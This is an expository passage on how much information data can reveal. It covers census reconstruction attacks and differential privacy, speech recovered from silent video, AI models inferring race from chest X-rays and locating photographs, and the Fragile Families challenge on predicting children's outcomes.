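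Suppose there are 10,000 people, so √n is 100, every published count is within 2 of the truth, and a candidate list of secrets is wrong about 1,000 people. For a random half of the population, the candidate's count will typically differ from the true count by about 16, which is half the square root of 1,000. To fit the published count, the candidate's count must also be within 2 of it, and so within 4 of the true count. This happens at most about 22 per cent of the time.

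Each published count therefore provides about 2.2 bits of evidence against such a candidate. There are 2^10,000 possible lists, so about 5,000 counts should eliminate practically every list that is wrong about 1,000 people or more. Shannon used the same logic to calculate how much text rules out all the wrong keys to a cipher.

Larger errors prevent this. Suppose each count may be wrong by up to 200, which is twice √n. The agency could then make up a list that has the right number of yeses but is wrong about half the people, making it no more accurate than guessing by coin toss. If the agency computed all 5,000 counts from this list, they would typically differ from the true counts by about 35 and almost certainly never by more than 200, so an attacker could not tell the false list from the true one.

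Even errors this large would not protect people's secrets if the agency published a count for every possible group, though 10,000 people form 2^10,000 groups, too many to publish. One of these groups would be the people whose secret is 1 but whom a candidate lists as 0. The true count for that group is its size, and the candidate's count is 0. If both are within E of the published count, the group has at most 2E members. The same limit applies to people wrongly listed as 1, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4E people. With E = 200, that is 800 out of 10,000.

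Attacks of this kind also work in practice. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes successful ones on Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to answer questions about private data with less noise than the theory seems to require.

### The 2010 census

The United States Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, nearly 500 for each of the country's 309 million residents. Many described a single census block, and some blocks had only one inhabitant. To protect privacy, the Bureau swapped the locations of some households before producing the tables, and otherwise relied on aggregating people's answers. It was much stricter about individual records, releasing only a 10 per cent sample that located people no more precisely than to an area of at least 100,000 people.

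Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether individual records could still be reconstructed from the published tables. The figures here come from a later version of the paper, which the *Harvard Data Science Review* has accepted. The Census Bureau funded the study, and its employees and contractors carried it out.

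The reconstruction used 34 tables on sex, age, race and ethnicity, containing about 5 billion independent statistics. For each block, the tables directly gave the number of males and females in 38 age groups (single years up to 21, then mostly five-year groups). Software then searched for a race, an ethnicity and an exact age for each person that would fit all the tables.

Abowd and colleagues compared the reconstructed records with the original census answers and found that 46.6 per cent matched on every characteristic. When the age only had to be in the right group, 91.9 per cent matched. Most of the mismatched records therefore had a wrong age within the right group, and the block tables did not determine exact ages within those groups.

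Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables, and that the Bureau had reported only one. This is a good objection to claims about exact ages, but Abowd and colleagues show that when ages are given only in groups, just one set of records fits the tables in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks. Those blocks have 97 million residents. Over the whole country, any other solution could differ from the records behind the tables for at most 20.1 per cent of people. An outsider could verify this using only published data.

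The reconstructed records have no names, but an attacker can add them by matching the records to a list of people with their addresses, sexes and ages. The attacker can then find each person's race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues tried two lists and checked the results against the confidential census. With a list from four commercial data companies, they correctly matched 68 million people, or 23.9 per cent of those on it. With names, addresses, sexes and ages taken from the census itself, to imitate an attacker with excellent data, they correctly matched 208.5 million, or 75.5 per cent.

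The Bureau had earlier estimated that an attacker with excellent data could re-identify about 180 million people. John Abowd, then its chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

### Would guessing do as well?

Ruggles and Van Riper, two population researchers at the University of Minnesota, thought the results were much less alarming. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021) pointed out that the Bureau had not compared its reconstruction with random guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks using the national distribution of ages and sexes, then drew random combinations of age and sex. Somebody on the block had the drawn combination 52.6 per cent of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity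 on their block would be right 77.8 per cent of the time. Together, the two guesses would match a real person about 41 per cent of the time, not far below the 46.5 per cent that the Bureau was then reporting for its reconstruction.

The two percentages are not quite comparable, because Ruggles and Van Riper let any number of guesses match the same person. If a block had one 40-year-old man and they guessed "40-year-old man" ten times, they would score ten matches. Abowd and colleagues used each real record only once. Ruggles and Van Riper acknowledged that guessing did badly on small blocks. On blocks with fewer than ten people, it got age and sex right only 2.6 per cent of the time, while the Bureau's reconstruction matched on all four characteristics in just over 20 per cent of cases.

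Still, they were right to ask for a *baseline*, the score someone could get by guessing from general knowledge without the data in question. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) made a similar criticism, using each block's majority race as the guess. Abowd and colleagues later added two baselines. One always guesses the most common race and ethnicity on the block, and the other guesses each combination as often as it occurs there. The table shows how often each method was right about the people for whom it gave an answer.

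| Method | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, census-quality list | People unlike their neighbours, commercial list | People unlike their neighbours, census-quality list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Most common on the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| In proportion to the block | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The critics were right for the population as a whole. With the commercial list, guessing the most common race and ethnicity did better than solving billions of equations. The list was so poor that even with the original census records, an attacker would have been right only 49.4 per cent of the time. The reconstruction also did badly partly because, when several solutions fitted a block, the software took the first it found rather than the most likely one.

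The last two columns cover people whose race or ethnicity was not the most common on their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age group, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. For them, the reconstruction was right about 95 per cent of the time and guessing usually failed. Abowd and colleagues put this group at 3.4 million people. Even with the census-quality list, the attack gave answers for only 2.4 million of them, and 2.3 million of those answers were correct.

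This comparison somewhat favours the Bureau because it includes only people for whom the most common guess was wrong, so that guess was bound to fail. The Bureau used the true answers to select these people, whom an attacker could not identify in advance. But the proportional guess could still be right, and the gap between 21 and 95 per cent is too large to dismiss.

Abowd and colleagues argue that the right baseline is what an attacker could have inferred if the person had never answered the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 per cent of residents described themselves as white in 2020. Someone who guesses that a particular resident is white will probably be right, but would have been just as confident if that resident had not taken part. The guess relies on information about the county, which the census is meant to provide, and on almost nothing specific to the resident.

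Learning that a resident of Lincoln County is white provides 0.05 bits of information, while learning that a resident belongs to the other 3.3 per cent provides 4.9 bits, about a hundred times as much. An overall accuracy score counts each as one correct answer, so it hides most of what the data revealed, because anybody could have guessed most of the correct answers. To measure how much a method extracts from data, we need to compare it with the best available guess, separately for the people whom that guess gets wrong.

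Other researchers have since built baselines into their experiments. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2023) describes an attack that ranks reconstructed records by how likely they are to be real. The attack did much better than guesses based only on the population the data came from, so it must have used information in the published statistics.

The critics also doubt that anybody would bother with such an attack. Ruggles argues that an attacker would give up after realizing that most of the reconstructed data was wrong. This argument is weaker now that an attacker can work out which blocks have only one solution. *It's None of Their Damn Business* points out that nobody outside the Bureau is known to have used census data to reveal an identified person's answers. This suggests that the practical danger has been small, though an attacker might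 have good reasons to keep a success secret. Race and sex may also be easy to find elsewhere, but Abowd and colleagues warn that other census tables could reveal whether a child was adopted or whether a household had more people than its lease allowed.

### Differential privacy

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a standard called *differential privacy*, which limits what a publication can reveal about any one person. The agency adds random noise to its figures. Let D and D′ be two versions of the database that differ only in one person's answers, and let M be the noisy procedure that produces the tables. The procedure meets the standard if, for every possible set of published tables s,

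P(M(D) = s) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) = s).

The likelihood ratio between any two sets of answers that a person might have given is at most e^ε, where the agency chooses ε. The tables can thus provide at most ε/ln 2, or about 1.44ε, bits of evidence for one set over the other. If ε is 1 and an attacker initially considers two answers equally likely, the tables can raise the probability of one of them to at most 73 per cent. This limit holds even if the attacker knows everyone else's answers. More computing power doesn't help either, because no calculation on the published tables can add evidence to them.

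For a single count, the agency can meet the standard by adding noise x with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). One person can change the count by at most 1, so their data can make any published figure at most e^ε times more or less probable. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would matter a lot for a block of three people but very little for a city.

Each further publication weakens the protection, because the likelihood ratios multiply and the values of ε add. Ten counts with ε = 1 each would allow a ratio of up to 22,000. An agency that wants to publish more figures with the same overall protection must therefore add more noise to each. With methods that allow a tiny chance of exceeding the limit, the noise needs to grow roughly as the square root of the number of counts. For n counts about n people, the errors would be around √n, which is also the error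 size at which Dinur and Nissim's attack stops working.

Differential privacy does not prevent someone from guessing that a resident of Lincoln County is white, since one person's answers hardly affect that inference. If ε is large, the formal guarantee is weak, so agencies also need to test how well the noise protects against actual attacks.

### What the noise cost in 2020

The Bureau used a system based on differential privacy for the 2020 census. To test it, Abowd and colleagues applied the same system to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. For people unlike their neighbours, the reconstruction was right only about 22 per cent of the time, almost the same as guessing in proportion to the block's makeup. It also gave an answer for far fewer of them.

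The protection reduced accuracy, especially for small blocks. The next table shows how many reconstructed records matched the original answers on sex, age group, race and ethnicity.

| Residents on the block | 2010 tables | Same data with the 2020 noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 74.0% | 8.0% |
| 10–49 | 93.0% | 18.2% |
| 250–499 | 91.4% | 52.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 91.7% | 76.0% |
| All blocks | 91.9% | 36.6% |

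Detailed figures for a small block therefore no longer reliably describe the people who live there. Totals for larger areas are much less affected, because an error of a few people makes little difference to a large count. The Bureau added no noise to the state populations, which determine each state's number of seats in Congress. Abowd and colleagues say that the tables are still accurate enough for drawing voting districts, while Ruggles and Van Riper expected the errors to make census data significantly less useful for social, economic and health research. These judgements are compatible, since a district combines many blocks and a researcher may need the details of a few.

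Older methods performed worse in the Bureau's tests. With half of all households swapped, the attack was still right about 76 per cent of people unlike their neighbours, and most statistics were far less accurate than under the 2020 system. The 1980 census's rules for withholding figures would have removed up to 87.7 per cent of the block tables that states use to draw districts.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department nevertheless banned the Bureau from adding noise. Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the Bureau must now either make its figures less detailed or withhold them. A department spokesperson said indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its data. Abowd, who has since left the Bureau, expected most people who draw political maps to find the less detailed tables unusable. Talking Points Memo's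 *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that Bureau officials conceded in August that the ban would prevent them from publishing some data.

The order followed false claims that the noise had given Democrats extra seats in Congress. Ruggles has criticized the Bureau's experiment, but he said in Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* that the method could not possibly have affected the number of seats. Withholding figures does not guarantee privacy either. The imaginary agency withheld every figure based on fewer than three people, yet readers could still work out the age, sex, race and marital status of all seven residents from its table.

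## Facts recovered from photographs, X-rays and silent video

The census asked people for the facts that an attacker could recover from its tables, but cameras and X-ray machines also record facts that nobody meant to collect. These facts are often spread so thinly over an image that no one can see them. Researchers have used such recordings to recover speech, patients' self-reported race and the places where people took photographs.

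### Speech from a crisp packet

The changes in air pressure that make up sound cause light objects to vibrate. In *The Visual Microphone*, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) filmed such objects with a high-speed camera and turned the vibrations back into sound. In one test, a person recited "Mary had a little lamb" near a crisp packet while the camera filmed it through soundproof glass from 3 to 4 metres away. The speech they recovered from the silent video was noisy but comprehensible.

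The vibrations are tiny. In another test, the camera stood about 2 metres from the packet, and each millimetre of the packet covered 17.8 pixels. A tone of 300 hertz (vibrations per second) moved the image by about 0.006 of a pixel, so the packet moved about 0.0003 millimetres.

A camera can record such a movement because each pixel measures the average brightness of a small area. If the edge between a black stripe and a white one runs down the middle of a pixel and moves by 0.006 of a pixel, the pixel's brightness changes by 0.6 per cent of the difference between black and white. But random fluctuations in brightness are often larger than that, so one pixel is not enough to reveal the movement.

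Averaging over many pixels solves this problem. Suppose each of N pixels gives an estimate of the movement with a random error of standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum of the errors has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The standard deviation of the average is therefore

σ/√N.

The movement is the same in every pixel, so averaging does not reduce it.

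Suppose a single pixel can measure the packet's position only to within half a pixel, an error about 80 times the movement. Averaging all 192,000 pixels in the image (400 × 480) would divide the error by the square root of that number, 438, reducing it to 0.0011 of a pixel, about a fifth of the movement. If the movement and the errors both follow bell-shaped distributions, one pixel provides about a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about the movement. The whole frame provides about 2.4 bits, which averaging makes usable without adding to them.

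Averaging works only for independent errors. If the camera shakes, the error is the same in every pixel, so averaging does not remove it. Davis and colleagues checked for camera shake by filming a brick, which is too heavy and rigid for sound to move much, and recovered almost nothing from it.

The method splits each frame into patterns of different sizes and directions and tracks how far each pattern shifts. It gives more weight to areas with strong texture, because a blank surface looks the same after it moves. It then lines up the resulting signals, adds them together and filters out noise.

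Davis and colleagues found that the ratio of signal to noise is roughly proportional to

movement in pixels × √(number of pixels on the object) ÷ noise per pixel.

With the same lens, doubling the distance halves the movement in pixels. It also leaves a quarter as many pixels on the object, which halves the square root of the pixel count. The ratio falls to a quarter, so recovering speech from far away requires a powerful zoom lens.

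The researchers also tried a harder test than a familiar nursery rhyme, playing six recordings of standard test sentences next to a crisp packet. The speech recovered from silent video averaged about 0.69 on a calculated intelligibility scale from 0 to 1. A laser instrument designed to measure vibrations averaged just over 0.72, but it needed reflective tape on the packet. In most of these experiments, the sounds were at least as loud as an actor's stage voice.

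### Frame rate and pitch

A camera needs more than two frames per cycle to record a vibration. It can capture frequencies below 1,100 hertz at 2,200 frames a second, the rate in most of the speech tests. An ordinary video at 30 frames a second, like the one in Yudkowsky's story about the apple, captures only vibrations below 15 hertz, which are too low for people to hear.

Faster vibrations leave ambiguous traces in an ordinary video. A 440-hertz note can put an object in the same position in every frame as a 10-hertz wobble, because the object completes many extra cycles between frames. The frames are then equally likely under either vibration, a likelihood ratio of 1, however good the picture is. On their project page, Davis and colleagues say that old silent films, with only 12 to 26 frames a second and poor image quality, probably contain too little information for their method.

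Many modern cameras partly avoid this limit by accident. The sensors in most phones read the image one row at a time, so each row shows the object at a slightly different moment. Davis and colleagues used this effect with an ordinary camera that recorded 60 frames a second, each with 720 rows. It read a row every 16 microseconds, a rate of about 62,000 samples a second, but paused for 5 milliseconds between frames. About 30 per cent of the samples were therefore missing, and software had to fill the gaps.

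The exposure time then limited the highest frequency the camera could capture to about 2,000 hertz, instead of 30. The camera exposed each row for 1/2,000 of a second, and a vibration above 2,000 hertz moves the object back and forth within that time, which blurs the row instead of shifting it. But a row has only 1/720 as many pixels as a frame, so by the rule for averages, the error in each sample was √720, or about 27, times as large. The team still recovered sound from a video of a sweet packet next to a loudspeaker playing a reading of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

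Bonneel's *The Visual Microphone*, an independent review of the team's released code, found that the code did not include the row-by-row method and that some of the high-speed videos produced errors. Outsiders therefore cannot easily repeat every result, though the physics is not in doubt.

Even unintelligible speech may reveal something about the speaker. In one test, Davis and colleagues recovered speech too poor to understand, but standard software could still measure the pitch of the voice well enough to tell men from women.

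### Race from chest X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, mainly three collections of chest X-rays from between 53,000 and 91,000 patients each. They define race as a social category, not a biological one. They found a signal that nobody has fully explained, whereas researchers in the video experiments knew which signal they were looking for.

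The measure of accuracy was the AUC (area under the curve). For Black patients, for example, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient from the other groups. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On new patients from the collection used in training, the chest X-ray models scored between 0.94 and 0.99. On the other two collections, they still scored between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the group. Accuracy was lower for mammograms, at 0.81.

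Radiologists widely believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from medical images, but Gichoya and colleagues do not report testing any radiologists. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* says that radiologists do no better than chance. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of Gichoya's co-authors, as saying they cannot do it. The comparison with AI models is a little unfair, since the models learned from tens of thousands of labelled images and radiologists do not practise this task. With similar training, radiologists might do better than chance.

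The researchers tested several possible explanations by predicting race from other information about the patients, or from altered images.

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays in which doctors found no disease | 0.94 |
| X-rays with bone density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |
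| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

If the model's scores in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.65 corresponds to an average of 0.2 bits of evidence for the patient's actual group, and an AUC of 0.98 to about 6 bits. The usual medical facts therefore account for very little of the evidence in the models' scores.

When the researchers trained a model on data with the same mix of diseases in each group, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the table suggests, but the AUC may also have been low because balancing the data left fewer images to train on.

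The cue was not confined to one part of the image. A ninth of the X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. When the researchers covered the areas that seemed most important to the model, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The AUC remained above 0.95 for images reduced to 160 × 160 pixels, and was still better than chance at 4 × 4 pixels. This is possible in principle because sixteen grey values can hold up to 128 bits, while the answer to a question with three options holds at most 1.6. After the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, the models still did well on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays.

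Many weak cues together might explain this. Independent cues add up just as the pixels in the silent video do, and about 50 of them, each as weak as the diagnoses, would give an AUC of 0.98. Ruling out each cue separately does not rule out the combination, and Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination could be partly responsible.

### The body or the machine

The cues could come from the patient's body or from how staff took the image. In a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the rays pass from back to front. If a patient is too ill to stand, staff often take the image from the front instead, which changes how the heart and lungs look. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) compared the two views in 112,104 X-rays. The odds of a consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, were more than three times as high in images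 taken from the front. The view therefore gives some information about the patient's health, though the study did not examine race. If hospitals used one view more often for one racial group, a model could learn to use the view as a cue to race.

In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report earlier findings that the X-ray view is a major reason models can detect race. They also note that models can predict race from a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, which removes all the anatomy from the image. Grey levels depend on both the machine's settings and the body, so either could explain this result.

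Their own experiment tested whether a model trained only to diagnose disease also learns to detect race. They trained a network on 11 kinds of diagnosis, kept its internal description of each image fixed, and trained a small added component to predict race from that description. The AUC was 0.64 on new patients from the same collection and 0.62 on a different collection. By the same calculation as before, that is less than 0.2 bits of evidence. An image can therefore contain a strong cue that a diagnostic model hardly retains. Cropping the images around the lungs reduced the AUC to 0.59 on the second collection but made no difference on the first, so this result is weak evidence about where the cue is.

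Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to describe in words the cues a classifier uses to predict race from chest X-rays. They trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays from White, Asian and Black patients, and it reached about 75 per cent accuracy. They then used language models to compare the images it had confidently classified as White with those it had confidently classified as Asian. The White group had more medical devices, such as implanted ports for giving drugs, and more signs of disease. Shen and colleagues conclude that such models rely largely on non-biological cues.

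That conclusion goes too far. On the team's own benchmark, which has known answers, the top description was correct only 47 per cent of the time. The system can also describe only features that appear in radiology reports, such as tubes and fluid. If the classifier relied on a faint texture across the whole image, the system could not describe it and would list other differences instead. Devices cannot easily explain why Gichoya's models worked on a ninth of an image or on images that nobody could recognize.

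Studies of other kinds of scan have also had mixed results. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that models could predict race very accurately from heart MRI scans, even after the researchers removed the heart from the images. The areas that influenced the models most included fat under the skin and image artefacts. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), models predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart and did not work well at another hospital. The researchers concluded that the models were relying on other characteristics that differ between groups. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

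The models probably use cues from both patients' bodies and the way staff take the images. Gichoya's models worked on other collections, which suggests that they don't rely on a quirk of one hospital, but they could still rely on practices that many American hospitals share. More X-rays of the same kind may not separate the two kinds of cue, because they vary together. An experiment could separate them by assigning a hospital's machines, settings and positions at random. Any remaining ability to predict race would then have to come from the patient.

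### Finding where a photograph was taken

Locating a photograph to within 10 km narrows the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land to about one part in 470,000, which takes about 19 bits of information. *Where on Earth?* (2025) describes how researchers began in 2008 by matching new photographs to others with known locations. By 2016, they were training networks to choose among cells on a map. General-purpose AI models can now do the task without a specially built system.

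In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's new model o3 had identified the exact California beach in a photograph she had taken, though it showed little besides sand, waves and a kite under a grey sky. Some people suspected that o3 had used other information, such as the location data that phones save with photographs. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, whose title refers to a game of guessing where Google Street View scenes are, describes a more careful test. The first of its six pictures came from Street View, and the rest were old personal photographs that had never been online. The blog's author took screenshots of the pictures to remove any location data, and flipped them to make them harder to match with Street View.

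| Picture | True location | o3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Border of Texas and New Mexico | Right region, about 180 km from the spot |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| Student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
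| Close-up of brown water | Mekong River, Thailand | Ganges, with the Mekong fourth |
| Suburban house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The river photograph shows how much the answer can depend on knowledge from outside the picture. o3 had ranked the Mekong low because upstream dams now trap silt and have made the lower river less brown. When told that the photograph was from 2008, o3 put the Mekong first, but it still chose a spot near Phnom Penh, about 1,100 km from the right place.

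Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* collects results from readers who tried o3 on their own photographs. One reader tested it on ten, with the metadata removed. It placed four within about 3 km, sometimes after being asked to be more specific, but it placed a scene from Illinois in Japan, 10,500 km away, and one from Buffalo, New York, in Wales. The median error was about 255 km and the average about 2,100 km. Others reported that it mistook mountains in Kyrgyzstan for Colorado and was often off by thousands of kilometres on streets in Siberia.

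The reader with the ten photographs noticed that o3 did best at tourist destinations, which people photograph often. Its success in Nepal fits this pattern. Another reader argued that anyone planting a home-made flag among high mountains was quite likely to be near Everest, so the model could have relied as much on knowledge of hikers as on knowledge of rocks. That would be a legitimate inference from a good prior, but it would mean the rocks were less informative than they seem.

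### Leaks, human players and newer models

Besides hidden location data, a chatbot's memory can leak clues to where a photo was taken. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison found that he had to switch off ChatGPT's memory to stop o3 from using what he had said in earlier conversations. Sam Patterson, a highly ranked GeoGuessr player, tested whether false data would mislead o3 by adding false coordinates to his images. According to Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (2025), o3 detected that the coordinates pointed to Bangkok but the scenery did not, and it did not use them.

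Patterson also played five rounds against o3 and narrowly lost. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes him saying that o3 got all five countries right and twice came within a few hundred metres. But it was closer than him in only two of the five rounds, and some others who tried the same images beat its score. According to Astral Codex Ten, about half of the images contained signs with place names. The blog also mentions a larger benchmark on which the best models roughly matched professional players. So in 2025 the models were about as good as the best people, but not clearly better.

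*From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested how accurately models could locate a large set of images from around the world. The median error was 4.2 km for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.2 km for o3. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, says that the benchmark has 6,152 worldwide images and bans outside tools and embedded coordinates. It reports that o3 named the right country for 89 per cent of images and the right city for 42 per cent. The model's average error was 288 km, 35 times the median, because a minority of its guesses were very far off.

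Newer models do not always do as well, because results depend heavily on the photographs. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested its own system, GeoSkill, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on several sets of photographs. The table shows how often each came within a given distance of the true location on two of those sets.

| Distance | GPT-5.2, Im2GPS3k | GeoSkill, Im2GPS3k | GPT-5.2, EarthWhere | GeoSkill, EarthWhere |
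|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 32.6% | 27.1% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| 25 km | 37.8% | 34.5% | 18.0% | 19.4% |
| 200 km | 48.8% | 56.3% | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| 750 km | 62.2% | 72.0% | 40.5% | 45.3% |
| 2,000 km | 76.7% | 81.2% | 61.5% | 78.8% |

GPT-5.2's median error was therefore a little over 200 km on the first set and between 750 and 2,000 km on the second. GPT-5.2 may not be worse than o3, since the two were tested on different pictures, but these results show that the median error of 8 km is a poor guide to how well a model would do with an arbitrary photograph.

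The figures for long distances also need a baseline, because someone who always guessed the middle of Europe would probably be within 2,000 km for many holiday photographs. Models may also have seen Im2GPS3k's photographs during training and memorized them, since the dataset has been public since 2017. On Im2GPS3k, Gemini 3.0 Flash came within 10 km for 18.5 per cent of the photographs but within 2,000 km for only 29.2 per cent. A model that places so many photographs within 10 km should get the right part of the world much more often, so it may have failed to give a usable answer in many cases.

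These figures date from April 2026, and *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), published in November, has since introduced a test of interactive geolocation.

### How much each method had to learn first

The models that recovered facts from a single X-ray or photograph had already learned from a great deal of data. One of Gichoya's models learned from the X-rays of about 32,000 patients, all labelled with their race. Without those labels, it could perhaps have sorted the images into groups, but it could not have linked the groups to race. The models that locate photographs had learned from vast collections of text and images. Both cases support the idea that data can hold facts that experts overlook, but not the idea that a mind could recover such facts without much experience of similar data.

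The video method needed no examples of crisp packets paired with speech, because its designers already knew from centuries of physics how sound moves objects and how cameras record movement. They could also calculate in advance how much an extra metre of distance or a longer exposure would degrade the recovered sound. Nobody can make a similar calculation for the models that identify race from X-rays, because it isn't known what they are detecting. A new scanner or a different way of processing images might therefore weaken the cue without warning.

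A photograph may contain enough information to locate it even if a model fails to do so. o3 could not tell that the lawn was in Michigan, but someone who knew more about grass might have been able to. If a later model correctly located many such close-ups that it could not have seen before, that would show that the information had been there. If every model failed, it would still be unclear whether the pictures contained enough information.

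## Predicting how children's lives turn out

Some of the facts that will decide a child's future do not exist yet when researchers try to predict it. In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict how several thousand American children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. The teams used one of the richest data sets in social science, but none of them made accurate predictions.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

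The data came from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed parents, teachers and eventually the children, tested the children, and visited their homes.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the competition in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They ran it before outsiders could see the answers from age 15. They gave the teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. For half of the families, they also gave six outcomes at age 15: the child's average school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost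 a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other families.

The organizers scored the predictions with R² on held-out data, meaning families whose outcomes the teams had not seen:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

Here yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome among the families used for training. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the training average for everyone scores 0. Suppose three children have grades of 2, 3 and 4, the training average is 3, and a model predicts 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The model's squared errors add up to 0.5, and those from predicting the average add up to 2, so the model's R² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

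The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11 per cent. If guessing the average gave a typical error of 0.70 of a grade point, the best model would reduce it to about 0.63. For quantities with a bell-shaped distribution, an R² of 0.2 corresponds to 0.16 bits of mutual information between prediction and outcome.

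Salganik and colleagues also built a baseline with only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome (or something close to it) at age 9. The best entries predicted only slightly better than this baseline, and many did worse.

A prediction with a low R² can still be useful, especially for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* (2025) reports that only 6 per cent of the training families had been evicted. If a model correctly gave a tenth of families a 22 per cent risk of eviction and the rest a 4 per cent risk, its R² would be only about 0.05, but a charity could use it to decide which families to help first. A landlord who rejected everyone in the high-risk group would be wrong about nearly four in five of them.

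The teams used many different methods but made similar predictions. For each outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams also predicted poorly for the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, so the choice of method seems to have mattered little. But all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, so their agreement does not show that the 12,942 variables contained no more useful information.

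### Four reasons for a low score

Sara McLanahan, one of the study's founders, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). The study may also have recorded the important facts too crudely, or included too few families for anyone to learn how those facts affect the outcome.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, provide a way to separate these explanations. Imagine a large group of children with identical values on all 12,942 variables. Their grades at 15 would still differ, and the best possible prediction for each of them would be the group's average, E(Y|X), where Y is the outcome and X stands for all the variables. The expected squared error of any prediction f(X) is then

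E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y|X))²].

The first term is the *irreducible error*, the variation in outcomes among children who look identical in the data. The second is the *learning error*, which arises because the model's prediction differs from the true average for those children. A better method can reduce only the learning error.

Missing facts, crude measurements and later events add to the irreducible error, while having too few families adds to the learning error. The word "irreducible" is slightly misleading, because this error depends on which variables the researchers have. It falls if a new variable distinguishes children who previously looked identical.

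The four explanations predict different results from collecting more data:

| Cause of the low score | Effect of more families | Effect of more or better variables |
|---|---|---|
| Important facts not recorded | None | Better predictions, if the new variables include those facts |
| Facts recorded badly | None | Better predictions, if the measurements are finer |
| Too few families | Better predictions | Possibly worse predictions |
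| Later chance events | None | None, unless the variables help to predict those events |

Adding variables can make predictions worse because a model then has more to estimate from the same families. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who narrows the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and lets each pair have a combined effect. The model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 families.

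### Interviews with forty families

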